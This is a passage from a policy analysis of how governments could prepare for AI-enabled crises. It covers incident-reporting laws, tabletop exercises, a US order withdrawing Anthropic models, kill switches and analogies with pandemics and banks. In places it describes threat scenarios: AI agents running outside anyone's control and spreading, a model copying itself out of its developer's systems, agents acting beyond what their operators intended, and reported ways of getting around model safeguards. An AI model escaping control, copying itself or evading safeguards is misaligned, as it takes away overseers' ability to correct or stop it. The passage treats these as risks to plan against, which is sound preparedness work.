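The breach was part of a wider pattern. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) describes several weeks of unauthorised activity on federal networks that "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools. The secretariat says such tools can chain the stages of an attack and repeat them across many targets. Many of the weaknesses are already well known, but attackers find them sooner, leaving less time to patch. Like the British government, Canada published no technical evidence and named no attacker.

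Canada defended itself by taking public services offline while staff installed patches, sometimes before anyone had broken in. The government took the armed forces' recruitment portal offline after suspicious activity. On 3 December the country's cyber security centre said it had found no loss of data there or anywhere else apart from the export system, according to The Canadian Press' *Cybersecurity centre reports no new breaches from apparent attack on federal networks* (2026). Closing a website as a precaution does more harm when it handles benefits than when it handles job applications, so a government that relies on such shutdowns needs to know beforehand which services it can close without serious disruption.

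Mark Carney, the prime minister, said that Canada also had offensive cyber capabilities and would use them if appropriate. To do so, Canada would need to know whom to target. The published British and Canadian statements do not connect the two attacks, though the Canadian statement mentions similar incidents around the world.

### What developers must report, and to whom

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to report serious incidents to officials. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets fixed deadlines. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will add a similar requirement when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

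| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Can the recipient take a model off the market? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office | Yes, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | No, though the state can seek fines for breaking the reporting rules |
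| RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in New York's financial regulator | No, though the state can seek fines |

In Europe, the institution that receives the report can also act on it, and its enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. In the United States, these roles are separate. California's emergency office, which coordinates responses to wildfires and earthquakes, can pass a warning on but cannot order a developer to take any action on a model. The Commerce Department has shown that it can give such orders, but neither state law requires developers to report to it. A Californian developer's warning might therefore have to be passed from the state to Washington before it reached anyone with the power to act.

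The laws would also have missed most of what happened in 2026. Anthropic discovered through testing that Mythos Preview was good at hacking, and nobody had been harmed. The definitions in SB 53 mostly require death, injury or a catastrophic risk, which the act sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The European definition covers disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is serious and irreversible. An attack that closed benefits websites for six days would probably meet neither definition. High thresholds spare officials many trivial reports, but they also exclude many near misses, the kind of event that air accident investigators learn from.

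A developer also cannot report an attack it does not know about. If the people who attacked the DWP used a commercial model, its developer might have seen thousands of harmless-looking requests to check code for errors. If they ran an open-weight model on their own machines, no company would have seen the requests.

Requiring victims to report attacks fills part of this gap, because the victim knows about the attack. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament at the end of November, would make providers of essential services such as health, energy and water report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. It does not cover government services, so it would not have required the DWP to report the November attack, though the department called in the national cyber centre anyway.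 Ministers have promised an amendment that commits them to review whether the rules should apply to government services too.

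## Which past failures are likely to recur in an AI shock

A past failure is likely to recur if its cause also applies to AI and nobody has dealt with it. In the table below, "uncertain" means the cause applies only in some AI shocks or some countries, and "unlikely" means it is absent or a government has largely dealt with it. The ratings are judgements about what would go wrong if a shock came in the next few years, not about how probable a shock is.

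| Past failure | Its cause | Is the cause present for AI? | Recurrence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans that failed on first use | Exercises skipped the early stages, and nobody had to act on the findings | Yes | Likely |
| Warnings that reached officials late | Those who knew first had reasons to wait, or nobody was measuring | Yes, most of all inside companies | Likely |
| Warnings that led to no action | Nobody had agreed on a trigger, and false alarms were costly | Yes | Likely |
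| Victims who did not know whom to call | No single body was clearly in charge | Less so for cyberattacks on British government departments | Unlikely for those departments, uncertain elsewhere |
| Officials without clear legal power | Legislators wrote the laws for older emergencies | Yes in Britain and the US, partly in the EU | Likely, but uncertain in the EU |
| Too few skilled people | Every victim needs the same specialists at once | Yes | Likely |
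| Too little of a vital product | Demand rises everywhere together, and spare capacity earns nothing | Only if a large provider fails | Uncertain |
| Countries that kept supplies to themselves | Sharing leaves the giver short | Yes for computing power, no for warnings | Uncertain |
| A response that relied on outsiders and luck | Companies and researchers held the skills and controlled the systems | Yes, more than before | Likely |
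| Lessons that nobody carried out | Attention faded before inquiries reported | Yes | Likely |

Most of the failures are rated "likely" to recur because most of their causes lie in budgets, laws and incentives, which an AI shock would not change. The failures rated uncertain mostly involve things that run out.

### What governments have rehearsed

The US government held its first AI exercise with private companies on 13 June 2024, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber agency, ran it as a four-hour discussion at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that more than 50 experts took part, including staff from Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir.

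The exercise covered only incidents that endanger an AI system, other systems that depend on it, or the information they store, according to the definition SecurityWeek quotes. That definition would exclude a case in which a model works properly but helps an attacker break into somebody else's network. CISA then ran a second exercise, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, to test a draft playbook for AI security incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the aims of both exercises and links to the first scenario, but it reports no findings.

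That same summer, Wasil and colleagues noted that the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks. They recommended a dedicated AI emergency unit, regular drills, a clearer division of duties between agencies, and a written plan for each main scenario with triggers for activating it.

RAND, an American research organisation, ran exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), published in July, describes the findings. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the ministers' own government had funded, for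 large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards appeared, and the ministers lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

Participants spent much of their time debating whether the problem was a national crisis or routine, because nobody had set a threshold beforehand. They could not decide which services to protect first, because their agencies had no baseline assessment of which were most exposed. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. Negotiations with other countries moved too slowly to help.

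RAND's American exercises simulate a meeting of the president's most senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants, using a scenario in which an AI-designed virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic. Participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need. Many people had also wanted these improvements before COVID-19.

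*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an earlier series of games that ran the same scenario four times. It opened with a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused the attack and were still spreading. Participants wanted a plan to find, track and shut down compromised systems, and said that the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one. In October 2025, RAND researchers separately argued for planning a response to loss of control. The general argument is that governments cannot foresee enough to prevent every such crisis through advance policy, but can still prepare for one.

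These findings are informed opinions about fictional events that RAND's designers chose. The scenarios also began late, when criminals were already exploiting FlowGPT at scale and the uncontrolled agents had spread around the world, so participants, like those in Exercise Cygnus, had little chance to practise noticing the first signs.

*Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that American lawmakers faced simulated AI-enabled attacks on US infrastructure in a July 2026 war game about Taiwan. In October, Japan's finance minister said that the G7 countries would hold exercises on AI risks to the financial system, but *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives no date for them.

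AI exercises also go out of date unusually quickly. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the AI Security Institute had found that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that continued, the tasks would be about five times as long after one year and almost 150 times as long after three. Hallett recommended holding pandemic exercises at least every three years, which would be far too rare for AI.

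### Who knows first, and who decides

Narayan's statement also includes a recent example of information reaching a government. Over the summer of 2026, AI agents left to complete tasks for hours or days did things that their operators had neither intended nor expected. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute itself were among the organisations that reported such incidents. This reporting compares well with what happened in Wuhan in January 2020. But officials could learn only of incidents that the operators had noticed and chosen to disclose, and a company has more reason to hesitate when an incident has harmed someone. Late information is therefore likely to recur in the most serious cases, where it would do the most harm.

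Responders may also know that something is wrong without knowing who or what caused it. In the American exercises, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system. A government might retaliate against a state it blamed for an attack, but it would need that state's help to remove a runaway model from computers there. Epidemics do not usually pose this problem, because doctors treat patients in much the same way wherever a virus came from.

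Even with better information, governments would still have to decide when to act. Bank supervisors have solved this problem for one kind of risk. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how regulators score the world's largest banks and automatically apply closer supervision and higher capital requirements to those that score above a set threshold. This works because banks report comparable figures. Frontier developers have adopted triggers too, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that these only lead to measures inside the company, that the thresholds differ widely between developers, and that nobody outside can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. Until governments have their own triggers, a warning about an AI model will probably start a debate like those in the European exercises.

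### Powers that officials would have to improvise

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience concluded that the British government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" involving AI, and that existing safeguards relied heavily on companies' voluntary commitments (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). The gap remained a year later. In an October 2026 press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, the Cabinet Office said the government would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover systems that evade human oversight. Officials were still working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents and how to collect reports of near misses.

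American officials had to rely on export controls when they withdrew Anthropic's models in June. A power improvised this way may work once and then fail in court, or it may not cover the company that needs to act. The Commerce Department could restrain Anthropic because Anthropic controlled access to its own models. It is much less clear which law would let an official order a cloud company to search its customers' machines for a copy of a model.

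The EU is better placed because the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. That power does little against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the EU's rating is "uncertain" rather than "unlikely".

### People and computing power

Surge capacity for an AI shock would consist mainly of specialists and computers. Participants in the American exercises noted that most people who understand advanced models work for private companies. A government could not train many more specialists during a crisis. If an attack hit several countries, their governments would turn to the same few firms, as NotPetya's victims did when they called Microsoft on the same day.

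A second possible shortage is of people who can do the work if AI stops doing it. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, argues that wrong forecasts could create this shortage even if AI never takes the jobs. Students avoid careers they expect to vanish, and employers stop training people they expect to replace. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, advice that Price calls premature.

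Price's main precedent is the shortage of COBOL programmers. Few courses still teach the language, although many government systems depend on it. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment payments running. Price wants state and federal governments to fund training and the preservation of skills in essential occupations, as a kind of reserve force.

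The proposal fits the evidence from earlier crises, but it would be hard to carry out. Skills fade without practice, as the owners of the standby vaccine plant in Baltimore discovered, so the reserve would need regular work. A hospital could have radiologists read one scan in 20 without AI. That would preserve their skills, but if the hospital employed only enough radiologists for that share, they could cover only about a twentieth of its scans in an outage and would have to choose the most urgent. A reserve large enough to replace the AI completely would cost most of what the hospital had saved by using it.

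Computing power may run short if a large AI provider fails. Suppose three companies serve all the demand for AI models, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each can handle a fifth more than its usual load. If the largest fails, the other two can take on an extra 10% of total demand, a fifth of what the failed company served. That could be enough for hospitals and emergency services if they went first. Nobody would have time to negotiate an order of priority during the outage, but governments could agree one with the providers in advance at little cost. The calculation assumes that customers can switch models quickly and that the failure does not affect all three companies.

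### Companies as responders

Governments will almost certainly depend on private companies in an AI shock, because those companies run the models and the data centres. The response can still work, as private experts did most of the useful work against Conficker and WannaCry. But Marcus Hutchins, who registered WannaCry's kill-switch domain, had nothing to lose by publishing what he found. The company that understands a dangerous model best may be the one that built it, and full disclosure could expose it to lawsuits or a ban.

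*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI companies were preparing for a public backlash after a disaster. According to Raw Story's summary of that report, *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026), senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn on them. They thought the most likely disaster was a cyberattack that knocked out services such as banking or the internet. Planning for public anger is prudent, and companies may also rehearse containing the damage, but a government should know which of the two a company has practised.

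Mengesha argues that companies prepare too little because they bear the whole cost of standby capacity, or of a commitment to slow down at a certain point, while the benefit goes mostly to others. Fixed triggers also take away managers' freedom to decide later. Mengesha therefore proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do, at what point and with what resources. A public authority would run the registry and look for gaps and contradictions in the plans. Companies with good plans might gain access to public computing power or government contracts, and some might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act.

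A registry would have been useful during the 2017 WannaCry attack, when the NHS had a response plan that its trusts had never tested together. The bonds are the weakest part of the idea, because somebody has to establish that a trigger was met before a company can forfeit its bond, and the company may hold the evidence.

### The Chatham House comparison

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House took a different approach in March 2026. They compared three crises and asked why some produced lasting reform. They call the response to the 2008 crisis interventionist, because central banks and finance ministries led it with extraordinary powers. WannaCry was networked, with companies and technical agencies working through informal contacts, and COVID-19 was improvised, with each country largely going its own way. The response to the 2008 crisis succeeded, in their account, because it met four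 conditions at once:

- the harm fell on all the major economies alike
- institutions able to respond already existed
- people understood what was happening and why
- a few bodies had enough authority to act quickly.

They say that the British response to WannaCry succeeded for similar reasons and that the response to COVID-19 did not meet the conditions.

Three cases cannot establish which conditions make reform likely. Four conditions that can each be present or absent give 16 combinations, and the study covers at most three. The 2008 crisis supposedly met all four conditions, so it cannot show whether all were necessary or whether one mattered most. Wilkinson and colleagues say that their chapter is not a comprehensive audit. Their later list of features that make reform likely drops concentrated authority from the first list and adds respect for technical experts.

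Some of the study's verdicts are also open to dispute. It acknowledges that people still argue about whether the 2008 response succeeded, then explains why it succeeded. It says that financial contagion was well understood, but AIG's own managers did not understand their contracts. The WHO and binding rules on reporting outbreaks also existed before COVID-19. They may have been too weak, but that is much easier to judge afterwards.

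The study's larger limitation for emergency planners is that it measures success mainly by the rules and institutions that follow a crisis. A disaster that killed thousands and led to a strong treaty would therefore score well. The best outcome would be for responders to shut down a runaway model in its first hour, but that would score poorly because few people would notice and no treaty would follow.

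The comparison is more useful as advice on preparing reforms. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment, an agreement to phase down greenhouse gases called hydrofluorocarbons. Negotiators had a full draft years before governments were willing to sign it. Agreements on AI could also be drafted before governments are willing to sign them, with separate parts for different kinds of crisis.

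### What the capability pilot adds

The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues paired 65 government capabilities with 28 scenarios, giving 1,820 pairings to assess. The team covered only 13 of the capabilities because, it says, its working time was limited.

It then assessed which capabilities a government should develop under several strategies. The most permissive strategy includes any capability that would help at least partly without severe side effects. Others include only capabilities that would not harm third parties, or only those that nothing could replace. Two kinds of coordination, mobilizing a government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, came first under nearly every strategy. The team suggests that a government could therefore start on these before deciding how much risk to accept.

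One rule, which counts only capabilities that would change the course of a crisis, gave a very different answer. Getting institutions moving passed in 4% of scenarios (about one of the 28 in the library), while cutting off a model already in use passed in 32% (about nine). Coordination helps a little in almost any emergency and rarely does much damage, so a permissive rule was always likely to rank it first. A government that took the permissive ranking literally might appoint a lead institution for every type of crisis and still be unable to cut off a model.

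Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses besides the small number of ratings. They assumed a generally competent government, so the results do not show what any particular country can do. They gave every scenario equal weight, so the results depend on which scenarios they chose, and a different team would have chosen others. The method also provides no triggers for deciding when to act.

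### General resilience or plans for AI

An emergency planner with a limited budget could reasonably ignore most of this and spend the money on general resilience, such as backup power, paper procedures, spare staff, reliable ways to reach people and good epidemic surveillance. Nobody knows what form an AI shock will take, and a detailed plan for the wrong one can do harm, as Britain's influenza strategy did. Mengesha and colleagues themselves write that capabilities built for one scenario rarely transfer well to others. Organisations can also use general measures during floods and strikes, which keeps people in practice and the measures funded. The Department for Work and Pensions relied on such measures after the attack of November 2026.

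When the open-weight model appeared in the second round of the European exercises, ministers had no developer to pressure. Much of the AI-specific part of a plan consists of ways to influence developers, so it would fail when attackers are hardest to stop. Hospitals that could keep working without their computers would be better off whichever model the attackers used.

Supporters of specific plans reply that general preparedness does not cover a few necessary steps. Backup generators, for example, do not help an official find out whether a model can do what its developer fears, or which cloud company is hosting a copy. The Cabinet Office says that an incident involving AI agents could spread faster and more widely than those that governments are designed to handle, and that handling one will require new expertise. The pilot's results support this argument. The gap between what its scenarios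 called for and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biology and 36% for cyber. These figures come from the team's own ratings, though it would be surprising if the order were reversed.

Disinformation is harder to place. In February 2026, a report from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, called for a dedicated strategy to counter AI-generated falsehoods after terrorist attacks and similar events (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). Officials would need to know how such material spreads. But rumours followed attacks long before AI, and giving people prompt, specific advice is already part of the remedy. Participants in the European exercises found such advice more useful than broad warnings.

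Britain has tried to combine the two approaches. The UK government calls its central framework for emergencies "risk agnostic" but bases separate plans for catastrophic risks on it. Frontier AI was also prominent in the general resilience report it published in July 2026, according to MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* (2026). The same month, Aldane's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) covered the government science office's scenarios for how AI might develop by 2030. Mengesha and colleagues object that these scenarios don't say what officials would have to do in them.

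For attacks, epidemics and outages, most of the money should go to general resilience, because it covers most of the consequences and its benefits do not depend on a forecast. The AI-specific measures are few and much cheaper: staff who can evaluate a model independently, contacts at developers and cloud companies who can be reached at night, a legal power to order a shutdown, and a trigger for using it. These would not have to wait for a better forecast either. An exercise could test this split between general and AI-specific spending by giving officials only their general plans, simulating a model that has begun copying itself, and recording when they first have nothing to do.

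## Where the comparisons with pandemics, banks and worms fail

Officials who prepare for an AI shock by studying earlier crises are reasoning by analogy. Most research on such reasoning concerns decisions about war, where leaders have often chosen a familiar precedent and overlooked how it differed from the problem they faced.

### How leaders choose a precedent

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong concluded in *Analogies at War* (1992) that historical comparisons shaped how American officials thought about fighting in Vietnam, and did not only help them sell decisions they had already made. He drew on interviews with senior officials and declassified documents. Officials inferred from the Korean War that American troops could hold off a communist attack in Vietnam, but that hitting the North too hard might bring in China, as it had in Korea. This helps explain why President Johnson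 escalated step by step. George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned in 1964 that South Vietnam, unlike South Korea, had no stable government and faced an insurgency rather than an open invasion, but he did not change the policy.

Leaders rarely search for the closest historical match. According to the political scientist Robert Jervis, as summarised in Mumford's *Parallels, prescience and the past* (2015), they favour events they lived through, events that marked their generation, and the last war. Anthony Eden had resigned as British foreign secretary in 1938 over the appeasement of Fascist Italy. As prime minister in 1956, he wrote to President Eisenhower comparing Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal with Hitler's early moves. The letter did not persuade Eisenhower, who opposed the invasion that followed.

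In experiments, psychologists have found that when a new story reminds people of an earlier one, the two usually share characters or settings, although the same people judge a comparison to be sounder when the causes match. An official who hears that a program is "infecting" computers is therefore likely to think of a disease, whether or not the two spread for the same reasons.

The choice of comparison can affect policy. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies for AI and cites a 2011 study on crime. Participants who read that crime was a "beast" leaned towards tougher policing, while those who read that it was a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those in public health. Most people in both groups still preferred policing, so the effect was modest. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* reports experiments in which analogies increased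 Americans' confidence in their leaders' decisions, which gives politicians a reason to offer a comparison even if it fits badly.

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They wanted decision-makers to separate what they knew from what was unclear and what they presumed (Donato 2024, *A Framework for Foresight*). When someone offered a precedent, officials would list its similarities to and differences from the present case, and May advised further discussion if they could not find at least three of each. Neustadt and May's example of good practice was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with the attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped turn Kennedy against the strike, and they dropped weaker comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade. Neustadt and May chose their cases knowing how each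 had ended, so Cuba is weak evidence that the method improves decisions, though the method takes officials very little time.

They also recommended asking what new evidence would change one's mind. They called this "Alexander's question" after Russell Alexander, a public health professor who advised the government during a health scare in 1976. That year a soldier in New Jersey died of a swine flu that resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. Alexander asked what evidence would persuade his colleagues to stockpile a vaccine rather than give it to everyone, but they never settled on an answer. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that did not come, and stopped after reports that some of them had developed a rare paralysing illness.

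### Epidemics have no opponent

If someone used AI to design a pathogen, the result would be an epidemic, and tests, masks and vaccines would matter for the same reasons as in 2020. A program that copied itself could also spread exponentially, so each day of delay would multiply the damage, as it does with a disease.

Unlike a virus, a human attacker has aims, and can read the government's plan beforehand and change tactics at once. If officials announce that they will disconnect a network when intruders have reached 1,000 machines, the intruders can stop at 900 and wait. Viruses also change, and Omicron infected many people who had immunity to earlier variants, but mutations are random and a successful one takes weeks to spread. Conficker's author took weeks to release a version that got around the volunteers' defences, whereas an attacker with AI agents might try new methods continuously.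 An AI system outside its operators' control might also react to attempts to stop it, though nobody knows how effectively.

Opponents who choose their targets also undermine herd immunity. In the simplest model, each case infects R other people, and an epidemic shrinks once more than 1 − 1/R of the population is immune. If R is 3, that is two-thirds. The remaining third are safer too, because the virus spreads by chance and has fewer people to pass through. But if two-thirds of hospitals repair a flaw, an attacker can scan for the others and concentrate on them. Surviving one attack also does not protect a hospital against a different method, whereas infection usually gives some protection against the same disease.

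Some AI harms would not spread. A faulty update to a model hosted on its developer's servers could reach every customer at once, and attackers could prepare for months and strike in one night. In either case, there would be no early cases from which to estimate a doubling time, and no period in which acting a week sooner would cut cases to a quarter. Counting victims works for disease surveillance, but for these harms officials would need to look for signs of preparation and near misses.

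An exercise for an AI attack should therefore include people who play the attacker and have read the government's plan. The risk that real attackers will read the plan is a reason to keep it secret, but secrecy about Exercise Cygnus kept care homes from learning what they needed to know. As a compromise, Mengesha suggests that the proposed registry of response plans share its scenarios widely but limit who can see the responses. A hospital needs to know what it will have to do, but it rarely needs to know the exact threshold for a national shutdown.

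### Nobody can print expertise

Customers might rush from a failing AI provider to its rivals and overload them, like depositors in a bank run. A believable promise can end a bank run. In September 2012 the European Central Bank (ECB) promised to buy the bonds of troubled euro-area governments without a preset limit. Those governments' borrowing costs fell, and the ECB never had to buy any bonds under the scheme.

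No public body could make such a promise about AI specialists or computing power, because it cannot create them the way a central bank creates money. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it announced its AI institute in 2023, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major AI companies spend in a week. They also cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, which works out to about £100 million every two hours. Most of that money pays for data centres rather than safety work, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in relevant skills. But a government that began hiring on the first day of an AI shock would compete with these companies for the same people.

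Trust is also hard to build quickly. Wilkinson and colleagues would give public AI institutes a formal role in a crisis, but the institutes would need to have been right in public several times before people relied on them in an emergency.

Lending also works because it can save a sound bank that is failing only because people expect it to. Most AI shocks don't depend on expectations in this way, and a model that helps attackers does so whatever the public believes. Officials who reassured customers about to stop using a compromised model would increase the harm. Reassurance would help only a provider that was working properly and losing customers because of a rumour.

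The financial comparison also encourages optimism about cooperation between countries. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the reforms after 2008 partly to the crisis having harmed all major economies alike. That overstates how evenly the harm fell, since Canada had no bank failures and China's economy kept growing by more than 9% a year. Governments can evidently cooperate when some suffer much more than others, if they all fear being next.

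An AI shock could be more one-sided. If an American provider failed and Chinese ones kept working, China's companies would gain customers. Nuclear history offers some evidence of how rivals behave when one is more exposed than the other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The same work concludes that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable. A plan for an AI shock should therefore not depend on help from a country that would benefit from the shock.

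### Patches and switches

The comparison with computer worms is technically the closest of the three. AI-assisted attackers mostly exploit ordinary software flaws, which victims can patch. The comparison is weaker when the problem is the AI model's own behaviour.

A patch for a worm corrects particular lines of code, and an engineer can rerun the old attack to check that it fails. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and a fault usually does not lie in any single one of them. The developer can train the model further or add filters that block certain requests and answers, but these measures make the behaviour rarer without showing that it has gone. If a repaired model refuses all of 1,000 randomly chosen harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 30,000 of 10 million such requests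 would succeed. Attackers also do better than random testers, because they keep changing a request until it works.

The American order against Anthropic in June 2026, which applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, concerned a problem of this kind. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Anthropic said that the government was worried about reported ways of getting around the models' safeguards, but called the weaknesses minor and common to other models. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. The controls lasted 18 days, but that period included negotiation as well as engineering, so it does not measure how long the repair took. Unlike with a worm, the two sides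 could not settle the matter by rerunning one attack.

A hosted model, however, is easier to stop than any virus or worm, because its developer can switch it off. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for all users late that day, while its less powerful models kept working. Hosting also removes the problem of slow patching, since a developer that updates its own servers updates the model for every customer.

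Responders can sometimes interrupt a model without stopping it completely. Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish a kill switch, which pauses the whole system, from a circuit breaker, which interrupts a model only when its output meets certain conditions. A circuit breaker might stop a model from solving the main technical obstacle to a biological attack while still letting it answer other questions. It is less disruptive than a kill switch, but it works only if its designers foresaw the dangerous output.

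Central control disadvantages other countries. The June order barred every foreign national from the two models, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. British and Japanese customers lost access because of a decision that their governments had not made and could not reverse. Nor could those governments have ordered the models switched off if neither Washington nor Anthropic had wanted it. A country that relies on foreign models should agree with the developers in advance on whom its officials would call and what they could ask for.

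Developers who release a model's weights give up central control of it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution (2025)* contrasts AI with nuclear technology, which requires rare materials and complex facilities, whereas a released model spreads cheaply. A released model is also more durable than a virus, because a file can stay on a disk for years and still work. Health workers eradicated smallpox by ending every chain of infection, which worked because the virus could not survive for long without a human host.

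Size affects what responders can do about such a model. In November 2026, Willison (2026) wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop. At half a byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 13.5 gigabytes. One with a trillion parameters would take up about 500, so most people who wanted to run it would have to rent or buy servers. Officials could ask cloud companies to look for the larger model, though Mengesha and colleagues note that cutting off computing power is easier for the country where the machines are. They could not search every laptop for the smaller one. Once a model that runs on a laptop has a dangerous ability, the remaining defence is to protect the targets. A government that expects open-weight models to acquire an ability some months after hosted ones should spend those months on that protection.

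### Speed, secrets and blame

Responders to past crises often had time to think. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every American bank for a week while officials decided which ones were sound. In 2008 and 2023 regulators made their hardest decisions over weekends, when markets were shut. Even COVID-19 took about four days to double in Britain. AI services have no closing hours, and Wilkinson and colleagues point out that AI systems operate faster than people can monitor them.

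Worms spread faster than officials could respond in 2017, so this problem is not unique to AI. An AI-designed disease, by contrast, would still spread at the pace of human contact. For faster crises, a government could authorise a duty officer to order a 24-hour pause, which would lapse unless a minister confirmed it. This makes most sense for reversible steps, such as pausing a model that can restart the next day. Cutting a hospital off from its patients' records may do irreversible harm.

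Information about AI is also harder to obtain. Epidemiologists can learn about a new disease from patients in any country, and bank examiners can demand loan records. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, AI regulators mostly lack the computing power to test advanced models independently and depend on developers' reports or voluntary access. Governments can also withhold information. The Commerce Department did not publish its June order, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Other developers therefore could not check their own models for the same weakness.

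The cause of an AI shock may also be disputed, as the origin of COVID-19 still is. The dispute over COVID-19 damaged cooperation between governments. With AI, a dispute could also lead responders to choose the wrong measure, as RAND's American exercises suggested. Switching off a model stops a faulty system but not an attacker who has moved to another model. Some events would be hard to classify. Mengesha describes a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but then fails to improve itself, which officials could call either a near miss or the start of an emergency.

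Uncertainty about where danger begins can also stop countries from acting together. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which people could pool money to prevent a disaster. When participants did not know how much money would be enough, contributions collapsed, even among those who preferred to cooperate. Governments might do better to agree on a simple event that would trigger a joint response, such as the discovery of any AI model running outside its developer's control, than to argue about how dangerous a particular model is.

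### Responders who need the failing system

People responding to an AI shock may use AI to find flaws in software, search records or draft advice to ministers, and the shock could deprive them of it. Earlier responders also lost staff and tools when COVID-19 made nurses ill and WannaCry left hospitals without email. But the officials who handled Lehman's collapse did not need Lehman's services to do their jobs.

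The June order against Anthropic is a small example. Because it covered Mythos 5, any organisation using that model to secure its software lost access along with everyone else. *Mayer Brown's Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models (2026)*, a law firm's briefing, describes the government's later decision to give specific trusted partners access before the general ban ended, which partly fixed the problem. A plan could name such partners in advance, so that defenders keep access when everyone else loses it.

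A model that gives wrong answers could be more dangerous to responders than one that has stopped. If attackers had tampered with a crisis team's model, its summaries might look normal but leave out the most important warning. Checking it against a second model helps only if the two fail independently. If each misses a given warning 1% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both miss it once in 10,000 cases, but two versions of the same model could both miss it as often as once in 100. Two products with different names may run on one developer's model, and different developers may depend on the same few cloud providers.

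Crisis teams should therefore know which of their tools use AI and who supplies them, and should run some exercises without those tools. The teams would probably work more slowly, and a government could measure the slowdown to work out how many extra people it would need if the tools failed.

### Shocks without a first day

Job loss fits none of the three comparisons, because it may have no clear starting point. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will eventually affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide. That figure includes jobs AI would change or improve as well as those it would replace, so it is not a forecast of unemployment.

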